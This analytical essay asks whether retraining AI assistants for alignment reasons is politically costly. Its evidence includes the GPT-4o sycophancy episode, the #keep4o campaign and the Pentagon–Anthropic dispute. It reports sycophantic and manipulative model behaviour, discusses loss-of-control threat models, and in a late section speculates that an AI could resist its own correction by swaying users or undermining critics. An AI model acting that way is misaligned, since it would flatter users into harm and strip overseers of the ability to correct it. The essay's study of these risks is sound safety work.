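Trial users had seemed to like the April update, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and later acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

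Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at this preference more closely in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts. On average, 51 percent of the models' replies cleared the writer of fault.

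Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's answer to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. In both, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic model, which took the user's side, or to one that didn't. In the live conversations, people who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

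Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to miss her sister's birthday after an argument. One model replies that she was looking after herself, and another responds with a question about how her sister might have felt. She may well prefer the first reply, and her sister, who would have welcomed an apology, doesn't rate either one.

The experiments measured what people said after a single exchange, so they can't show whether users would still prefer the sycophantic model after six months. The results also seem to conflict with the outcry in April. Perhaps people object mainly to flattery they notice, such as praise for an obviously terrible idea, but can mistake agreement about a family quarrel for good judgement. Or the people who complained may not have been the ones who had given the thumbs-up. If the first explanation is right, an operator that corrects the less obvious kind of sycophancy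 can expect lower ratings and little support.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. The launch included a correction, since OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Wu notes that later that month OpenAI also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements over GPT-4o. Removing GPT-4o was a separate decision, however, because OpenAI could have kept it available alongside GPT-5.

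Some users complained that the change had broken their working routines or that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper, weaker models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Others wrote about a personal loss. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

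By Sunday, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and that ChatGPT would start to show which model was answering. Only paying users got GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

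GPT-5 remained the default, so most people kept whatever correction it contained. Those who went back to GPT-4o probably included many of the users most attached to it, and these users may also have had the most to gain from a model that encouraged less emotional reliance.

### What did the protesters write?

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025, and two researchers read them all. About 13 percent mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work. One creative business, for example, had used it as a partner. About 27 percent expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6 percent did both. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

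Lai also tested whether the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a political complaint. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 percent also contained language about rights or consent, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. They weren't clearly more likely to contain language about friendship and grief. The link to rights language was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which made a claim about rights. But there were only 31 of these posts, and people who already see the change as a matter of rights may be more likely to write "forced". Lai treats the result as an association.

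The posts came from just 381 accounts, about four posts per account, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger. The percentages describe the campaign's early English posts and can't be applied to GPT-4o's users in general.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from August 8 and 9, more than 90 percent of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT. A third of the English posts didn't fit any category, often because they were memes or in-jokes, and some of those writers may have been attached to the model too.

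Naito also argues that attachment makes safety updates politically or commercially difficult, so regulators and companies have only a short time to change a model's behaviour. The study didn't measure this. Naito collected reactions to a product launch and didn't ask anyone whether they would accept a safety rule. OpenAI's quick retreat in August fits the argument, but its next two changes fit less well. GPT-4o's users opposed both, and many had been using it for even longer by then, but OpenAI didn't reverse either.

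### Routing sensitive conversations

The first change routed sensitive conversations to a different model, and it had the clearest safety purpose of all the changes to GPT-4o. OpenAI announced it on September 2, 2025, but many users seem to have learned of it only when they noticed a change in the answers later that month. A new petition demanded that OpenAI stop passing another model's answers off as GPT-4o's, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained that the switch was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it.

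The petitioners had a reasonable complaint about honesty, because someone who picks GPT-4o will assume that GPT-4o is answering. OpenAI could address this by naming the active model while keeping the routing in place. Other users wanted the routing to stop, and OpenAI had more reason to refuse them. Families had begun to sue the company in August, and in November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If OpenAI had ended a safety measure at users' request, lawyers in any later case could have cited that decision.

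The routing also took less away from users than the August removal of GPT-4o did. It applied message by message, so someone who used GPT-4o to write stories could keep using it for most of the conversation. People who talked to it about their unhappiness lost more, because the switch happened when they most wanted GPT-4o.

### The retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It gave product reasons, saying that later models had become warmer and more creative in response to the August complaints, and that users could now choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

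ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* converts this share into about 800,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. The true number could be lower or higher because OpenAI's figure is for a single day. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users are active on a given day, 0.1 percent of them is 400,000. But a daily count misses people who used GPT-4o only on other days that week, so the number who used it over a week must have been larger than the daily figure.

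Campaigners disputed the 0.1 percent figure that OpenAI published. In a petition in early February, they argued that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months, that users had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If one user in 20 had access to GPT-4o, then 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who could choose it, which is still a small minority.

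More people posted about GPT-4o in February than in August. Some shared screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and others flooded the comments on a live broadcast featuring Altman. A petition to keep the model, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures. OpenAI retired the model on the announced date.

### What did the campaign ask for next?

Wu's collection covers the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026, with posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by the reasons and demands in them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together.

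In 42 percent of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o. In 46 percent, they asked it to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In about 21 percent, they objected to routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions in the model's behaviour. They asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1 percent.

The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one under discussion, sorted the posts. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, using one human reader and five models on 200 posts. The accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a few thousand committed people produced most of the material. Even if every account belonged to one of the 800,000 daily users, fewer than one in 100 of those users posted under the hashtag.

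After the retirement, the campaigners asked for less and less. On February 28, about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. The petition from early February had asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for non-commercial research. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that would let anyone use them. Failing that, it wanted OpenAI to promise not to delete the model. 量子位 reported that OpenAI hadn't responded as of October 11. By then, the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, and the one for its weights had 472.

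The coalition argued that releasing GPT-4o's weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those ratings don't cover the faults at issue, which are emotional reliance and poor handling of a crisis. The March version predates the update that made the model flattering, but once people have the weights on their own computers, OpenAI can't route their conversations to another model or correct faults discovered later.

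A submission about the #keep4o campaign also appears in the written record of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum. The post complains that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional backing, while elderly, disabled and neurodivergent users have few ways to be heard. It asks Google not to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same way, and the reply suggests using the official feedback form.

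### How users got around the changes

Some users found ways to keep the old behaviour. While GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT, they could switch back to it manually after the system moved them to GPT-5. After OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, they could use it through the API, which has no ChatGPT router, but the model was not quite the same. On February 17, OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched ChatGPT's, and its most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI will withdraw the remaining snapshots in January 2027. In October 2026, a campaigner known as BlueBeba was still using GPT-4o for live video conversations.

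Others try to recreate the companion elsewhere. Lai cites earlier research by Jaime Banks, which found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users rebuilt their companion's persona on another service, while those who thought of the companion as part of the app grieved as if for a death. GPT-4o's campaigners mostly resembled the second group. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' models or the API, though people who had moved on may have stopped using the hashtag.

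These workarounds limit how many users a correction affects, since anyone who uses the old model through the API gets none of the new model's safeguards. But the workarounds take some technical skill, and the people who use them have less reason to campaign against the change.

### Had the newer models become colder?

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, each with ten messages from the user. The researchers ran every conversation five times on each model, and a language model scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 using criteria drawn from clinical practice.

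| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the newer model, GPT-5-mini, was better at recognising crises and worse at avoiding unsafe advice, and both of these differences were statistically significant. In a conversation about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

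This doesn't prove that the campaigners imagined the coldness. The scoring model's ratings may not reflect what they valued, such as humour or a familiar turn of phrase, and the best scores were already near the top of the scale. Each conversation followed a fixed script with no prior history, whereas many users had been talking to GPT-4o for months. GPT-5-mini was also a smaller version of GPT-5, and paying users had better models.

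Some of the benefits users reported were probably real. According to a Forbes report cited by 量子位, autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study with causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. Personal accounts are weaker evidence, because Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people can think highly of advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Still, a model that misleads some users can help others.

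Evidence of harm also came from outside OpenAI. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, which found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or false claims to users who seemed to believe them. That is a small share, and conversations that people choose to publish aren't a fair sample. But with 700 million people using ChatGPT every week, even a very rare fault could affect many of them.

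### How much of this was about safety?

Only some of these changes were clearly corrections. Luka acted because a regulator had identified a fault, the April rollback removed a fault that users had noticed, and OpenAI said the routing was for safety. The two changes that provoked the largest protests over GPT-4o were made mainly for product reasons. OpenAI removed the model in August to replace a range of models with one system, and retired it in February to stop maintaining a model that few people used.

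OpenAI may have had safety or legal reasons for retiring GPT-4o that it didn't mention. The lawsuits over the model were pending, and in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff had posted on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". One employee's post doesn't establish the company's motive, but it gave campaigners a reason to suspect that OpenAI wasn't telling them everything, and to take the decision as an insult.

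| Change | Warning | What users could do instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | Nothing within the app | Returned after seven weeks for earlier customers |
| Rollback of the flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | None | Use the version they had had before | Stood |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Use GPT-5 | Reversed within days for paying users |
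| Routing of sensitive conversations, September 2025 | Announced on September 2 | Use GPT-4o for other messages | Stood |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Use newer models with adjustable warmth, or the API | Stood |

Both retreats followed sudden changes that left users with no acceptable substitute. Before the February retirement, users had some warning, more alternatives, and six months in which the less committed could move to a newer model. OpenAI could also cite low usage of GPT-4o, which it couldn't have done in August, when the model had been the default until the day it disappeared. So the August reversal may have made the February retirement easier by delaying it until few people still chose GPT-4o.

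It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, since they all occurred together. The size of the protest doesn't explain the outcomes, because the February protest was larger than the August one but failed. The safety motive doesn't explain them either, since OpenAI refused to reverse one change made for safety and one made for product reasons, while Luka partly reversed a change that a regulator had prompted.

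### The retirement of GPT-5.6

By late 2026, complaints about model retirements had become common. In early October, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and its coding product on October 14, less than six months after launch. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), describes the angry comments that followed. It also raises the practical objection that newer models use more tokens to reason and can therefore cost more to run. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.5 for difficult work, so attachment to a companion is unlikely to explain all of the anger.

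GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on December 23, and GPT-6.2 Sol has become the default. The Spanish news site Qué! reports in *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) that users protested on X about losing their favourite model. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior. Users got about four weeks' notice, twice as long as GPT-4o's users got in February. As with GPT-4o, some describe the loss as painful, though nobody has yet counted or classified their posts.

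On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model these users want to keep, to give paying users shorter, more reliable answers and to correct them when simply agreeing wouldn't help (*改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限*, 2026). Its fans may like it for other reasons, such as its speed or its writing. But if people can become attached to a model that corrects them, anger at its retirement isn't enough to show that they are defending a flaw in the model.

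## Will alignment-motivated retraining be politically costly?

OpenAI kept most of its changes to ChatGPT despite the protests. But ChatGPT is a consumer product, and the faults were mainly flattery, emotional reliance and poor handling of people in crisis. Several AI safety researchers argue that if somebody discovers a more dangerous fault after companies and governments have come to run much of their work on AI systems, the people in charge may be unable or unwilling to fix it.

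### Who expects correction to become harder?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that aren't, such as reducing actual crime. As society hands over more decisions to AI, people at first correct the systems by choosing better measures. Eventually, Christiano thinks, any large fix will meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". In its early stages, this opposition would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down alone would also fall behind economically and militarily.

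*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five obstacles to stopping such a failure in time. Whoever stops first loses ground to competitors. People who profit from the AI systems lobby against limits. The metrics keep improving, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society loses the skills it would need to do without the systems. The systems may also resist. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that dependence on the systems and resistance by them were the main reasons to expect a lasting lock-in.

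*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such pressures reinforce each other. Companies that gain economic power by replacing workers with AI can use that power to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them gain more of it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse but the influence of AI companies as reversible. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. They catalogue ways of losing control but don't estimate how often each occurs. In one scenario, the people in charge know they should restrict a system or take it offline, but they don't, because revenue, essential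 services, powerful investors or their own reputations depend on it.

All five works are about something broader than retraining an assistant. Applied to retraining, their argument needs five premises:

1. Many people and organisations depend on how a particular assistant behaves.
2. Retraining it for alignment reasons takes away something they value.
3. Those who lose can hurt the operator more than those who gain can help it.
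4. The operator or government therefore drops, weakens or postpones the correction.
5. The cost of correction rises as dependence deepens.

Evidence for one premise doesn't establish the others. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent.

### Premise 1: people depend on a particular assistant's behaviour

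People depend on assistants, but not necessarily on a particular version. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate emails needs competent translations, which a corrected model can usually provide.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the best-known test of what happens when an assistant disappears altogether. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In a 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing online blocks also rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

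*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 programmers and reached a different result. In the short term, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50 percent drop is therefore uncertain, and the disruption may have been small or even helpful for some people.

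ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. A programmer who loses access to a chatbot can still write code by hand, but a company whose AI agent has handled its invoices for two years may have nobody left who knows the procedure.

Few individuals seem to depend on one version of a model, since few ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o by January 2026. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a small minority is enough people for a campaign. Dependence is more common among businesses, many of which use a fine-tuned model or a strict parser that ties them to the details of a model's answers.

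### Premise 2: retraining takes away something people value

The history of ranking changes is a poor guide here, because a change to an assistant affects people differently.

| Point of comparison | Rankings | Assistants | Effect on the cost of correcting an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Someone falls whenever someone else rises | Nearly everyone can gain, apart from negative flips | Lower |
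| Who defends the change | Businesses that rise | Often no organised group | Higher |
| Versions on offer | Usually one per country | Several at once | Lower, but old faults survive |
| Leaving | Few equal sources of visitors | Several rivals within easy reach | Fewer protests, more lost revenue |
| What people have built | Pages, stock and followings | Software, routines and attachments | Higher for agents and companions |
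| The state's role | Mainly regulator | Regulator and customer | Depends on what the state wants |

When ten shops compete for ten places in a ranking, an update that raises one shop must lower another. But all ten can benefit if an assistant stops inventing sources, though they may not notice.

Offering several versions lets people who dislike a correction avoid it for a while, which makes protest much weaker. But the people who stay on the old version may be the ones the correction was meant for. If 2 percent of users keep the old version and account for 40 percent of the harm, moving the other 98 percent removes only 60 percent of the harm.

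How much people lose also depends on the kind of change. Small, frequent fixes should provoke the least opposition to the operator. In the earlier example, a site complained only if it could gain more than $50 by complaining. By the same rule, a firm would accept 12 monthly fixes that cost it $40 each without complaint, but would protest against a single yearly update that cost it $480. Small fixes suit narrow faults, such as refusing to answer a harmless question. They also make it easier to introduce a bad change without announcing it, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

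People are more likely to object to a large change of character, such as making a model less agreeable, less intimate or less willing to act without permission. Some alignment faults lie in the traits by which Replika's users probably recognised their companions, so an operator can't always correct those faults without changing what attached users care about most. Most businesses would mind less, provided the answers still worked in their software. With good notice and a tolerable substitute, an operator can probably withstand the reaction to such a change, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o.

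Emergency withdrawal can be politically very easy or very hard. The rollback of April 2025 was easy because the fault was obvious and a familiar version was ready to take over. It would be much harder to withdraw an agent that books 2,000 appointments a day for a hospital group with enough staff to book only 800 by hand. A three-day withdrawal would leave 3,600 appointments unbooked, and a 30-day withdrawal would leave 36,000. The hospitals would press the operator to keep the agent running despite the fault, and many of their patients might agree. The unwillingness that Barrett and colleagues describe seems most plausible in cases like this.

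### Premise 3: the losers can do enough damage

Users can leave an assistant more easily than a website can leave Google. They should therefore protest less, but the first developer to correct a fault that users like risks losing them to rivals.

If an assistant has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, a correction that drives away 3 percent of them costs the developer $6 million a month. If every rival made the same correction, subscribers would have less reason to switch, and perhaps only 0.5 percent would leave, costing the developer $1 million a month. Acting alone therefore costs the developer an extra $5 million a month. The 300,000 people who leave might also find the same fault in a rival's assistant, in which case the correction would not have helped them.

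People may leave less often than this suggests, since few of the open-source projects in Kim's study switched to another company when they replaced a retired model. But those developers were choosing among working models, and someone who misses a companion may search harder for a replacement.

Large customers can do more damage than individuals, and a government can do the most because it also makes and enforces rules.

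### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over what the Department could use Claude for. They disagreed about contract terms, not retraining. Anthropic hadn't changed the model, and the Department wasn't defending a fault in it. But the case is evidence of how hard it is for a government to replace a model and how it can treat a developer that refuses its requests.

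Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts events described in a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

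On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

That deadline fell in early September. In June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that on September 11 the Department still had classified work on Anthropic's models but was about to finish moving it. In early October a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said the Department had stopped using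 the company's tools. The Department had used Claude to analyse intelligence data through a system called Maven, and had to move that work to other models.

The replacement took about seven months, roughly a month longer than the order allowed. The Department had plenty of money, a firm deadline and models from three large companies to choose from, though work on classified systems is probably slower than most other work. If Claude had developed a dangerous fault in March, the Department could not have switched to another company's model within days. Installing a corrected version of Claude might have been faster, because the contracts, security approvals and surrounding software were already in place.

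Government officials disagreed about the exclusion, and so did judges. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the official reaffirmed the exclusion in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in Northern California found in August that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one, finding "ample support" for the Department's view of the risk.

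Anthropic lost a major customer and spent months in court for keeping two limits on how the military could use its model. If it had instead trained Claude to refuse the same work, the Department could have tried to exclude it in the same way. The case therefore supports the premise that a customer that depends on a model can make a safety decision very expensive for the developer. Anthropic kept its limits, which shows that a developer may accept the expense.

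A government won't oppose every correction. An army, for example, has good reason to want an agent that doesn't delete files or send messages without permission. It is more likely to resist a correction that makes the model refuse orders, or one that arrives during an operation.

### Premise 4: operators give in

No operator is publicly known to have abandoned an alignment-motivated retraining of an assistant because the people and businesses that depend on it objected. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 comes closest, but OpenAI had removed that model for product reasons, and it kept routing sensitive conversations to other models. Google's retreat from its site reputation penalties in Europe suggests that a regulator can win concessions where individual users can't.

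An operator might also give in less visibly, by training a weaker correction in the first place. OpenAI responded to the complaints of August 2025 by making later models warmer. A company under pressure to restore warmth may also restore some sycophancy, although a model can be warm without being sycophantic. Outsiders could check for this by giving successive models the same conversations, including some where the user is clearly in the wrong, and counting how often each model takes the user's side.

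The political cost of a correction should also depend on who orders it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraints on development, and thinks governments may also face popular opposition. In an ordinary retraining, the company wants the change and uses its influence to support it. If a regulator orders a correction that the company dislikes, the company and its users can oppose it together, and the political cost would probably be much higher.

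Barnett suggests making restraint more acceptable by letting people keep using existing models while governments stop companies from training more dangerous ones. This wouldn't help when the existing model is faulty. But retraining is easier than restraint in one respect, because one company can do it without an international agreement or inspections of foreign data centres.

### Premise 5: the cost rises as dependence deepens

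Clarke compares dependence on AI with dependence on electricity. If research showed that electricity would make the future worse, Clarke would expect people to look for ways to modify the network and to try to discredit the research, but not to give up electricity. Early farming created a similar dependence. After several generations of farming, a community had more people than hunting and gathering could feed, and had probably lost some of the skills it needed to go back.

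Both examples are about abandoning a technology, whereas retraining is more like modifying the network. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers can't easily stop using AI, but it can replace a faulty AI bookkeeper with a corrected one. Dependence on AI in general can therefore grow without making each correction harder.

Frequent replacement may even make corrections easier. Tursio's later moves to new models were much quicker than its first, partly because it had built a standard set of tests. A firm that has to move every six months keeps such tests up to date and knows which staff to call, while a firm that stays on one snapshot for three years gets no such practice. AI systems can also do more of the work of moving software from one model to another as they get better at programming.

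*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to make people permanently lose influence, because they may still have the right to decide, other options to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Defense Department had all three when it replaced Claude.

Other trends could make retraining politically harder. Agents increasingly depend on other agents, so a change to one model can affect firms that have never heard of it. Governments are also using these models for work that they can't safely interrupt. Barrett and colleagues warn that safeguards can lose support after a period without accidents, because people conclude that the safeguards were never needed. Successful corrections have the same problem, since people can't see the harm they prevented.

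How much weight these trends deserve depends on the wider forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. Social disruption could instead slow AI development, or a visible accident could turn public opinion in favour of corrections.

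Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that a world only partly under human control wouldn't last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to fix problems such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do so, he thought they would lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

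Shulman's objection does not settle the political question, because people who know how to fix a feed may still profit from leaving it alone. Facebook's reluctance to repair its 2018 ranking is an example. For AI assistants, the claim that correction is politically costly looks weak for ordinary retraining, which operators do constantly, but much stronger for withdrawing a model that runs essential services.

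### Could a model rally users against its own correction?

Christiano wrote that if AI systems came into conflict with humanity, many people would probably sympathise with the systems. The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that people sometimes defend a model even without such a conflict.

That campaign is evidence of users' attachment, but it doesn't establish that the model intended anything. Training that rewards answers people like tends to produce a model people like, and some of them will then fight for it. This can happen even if the model has no goals about its own future. Studies of users' posts also can't show what the model told those users in private.

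A sycophantic model could strengthen a campaign against an update without any plan to do so. If a user writes that the update would be cruel, the model will probably agree and may help write the petition. It would be just as helpful to a user who wanted the old version gone. But people who are attached to a model are likely to talk to it more than its critics do, so its agreement would mostly encourage the campaign.

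A model's character can also outlast a correction because people write about it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Transcripts went viral, entered the training data of later models, and made the persona easy to reproduce. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. Admirers who publish thousands of conversations with a favourite model could unintentionally have a similar effect.

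Deliberate resistance by the AI system itself would be a different problem. Clarke suggests that a system trained to reach a target might oppose changes that would make it miss it. A narrow system with a daily goal could use only small tricks, such as giving better service to people who don't complain. A more general one could divide its opponents' attention, cut funding for research into alternatives or undermine influential critics. Clarke presents these as possibilities, not observed behaviour.

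Researchers could look for early signs that a model is biased against its own correction by asking it to assess the same proposed correction to itself and to a rival's model. If its objections were consistently stronger in its own case, this bias could sway users, whether or not it came from a goal. Researchers could then have users discuss an upcoming update with different versions of the model and measure whether support for the update changed.

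For now, companies are a more likely source of such campaigns than the models. Barnett warns that AI companies could use their systems to influence public opinion, and cites a case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site focused on discrediting critics. An operator that opposed a regulator's order to correct its system could reach millions of attached users through the assistant they already talk to.

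Some defenders may also believe that a model has interests and that retraining could wrong it. This moral claim should be judged on its merits, even if the model or its operator benefits when people believe it.

### Should users be able to resist?

An operator that can retrain its assistant without opposition can do so for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. It could train the model to favour the operator's products or keep people talking longer, or it could remove a limit that a government dislikes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which people can no longer influence institutions through their votes, purchases and work. Users who object to an update are exercising some of that influence.

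Resistance is valuable to the extent that it stops bad updates more often than good ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed updates, 80 are good and worth one point each, and 20 are bad and subtract two points each. If nobody resists, the total is 40 points. If users block 60 percent of the bad updates and 10 percent of the good ones, the total rises to 56. If they block 30 percent of both kinds because they dislike change, the total falls to 28.

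In April 2025, users noticed flattery that OpenAI's launch tests had missed. But they are likely to be worse judges of faults they enjoy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers more highly.

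## How can correction be kept affordable?

People who depend on an assistant will object less to a correction if it disrupts them less. The operator controls much of that disruption, because it decides how suddenly the old behaviour disappears and what people can use instead. Governments are also starting to claim the power to withdraw a dangerous model themselves.

### A plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for a research group called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Much of the plan is borrowed from how companies respond to cyberattacks. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected dependence on a model to become a bigger obstacle to correcting it as more people adopted it and used it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours,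 and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many people could build anything on them.

Their plan lets a developer choose a restriction that fits the problem. The developer can ban some users or allow only approved ones. It can also cap the number of requests, remove a feature such as web browsing, or forbid high-stakes uses. The most drastic option is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. If the agent that books hospital appointments began cancelling them without permission, its operator could remove its ability to cancel and let it keep booking.

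Customers whose work affects people's safety would agree on a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. In an emergency the developer would contact these customers first. Individual subscribers might get only an email and a public announcement. O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

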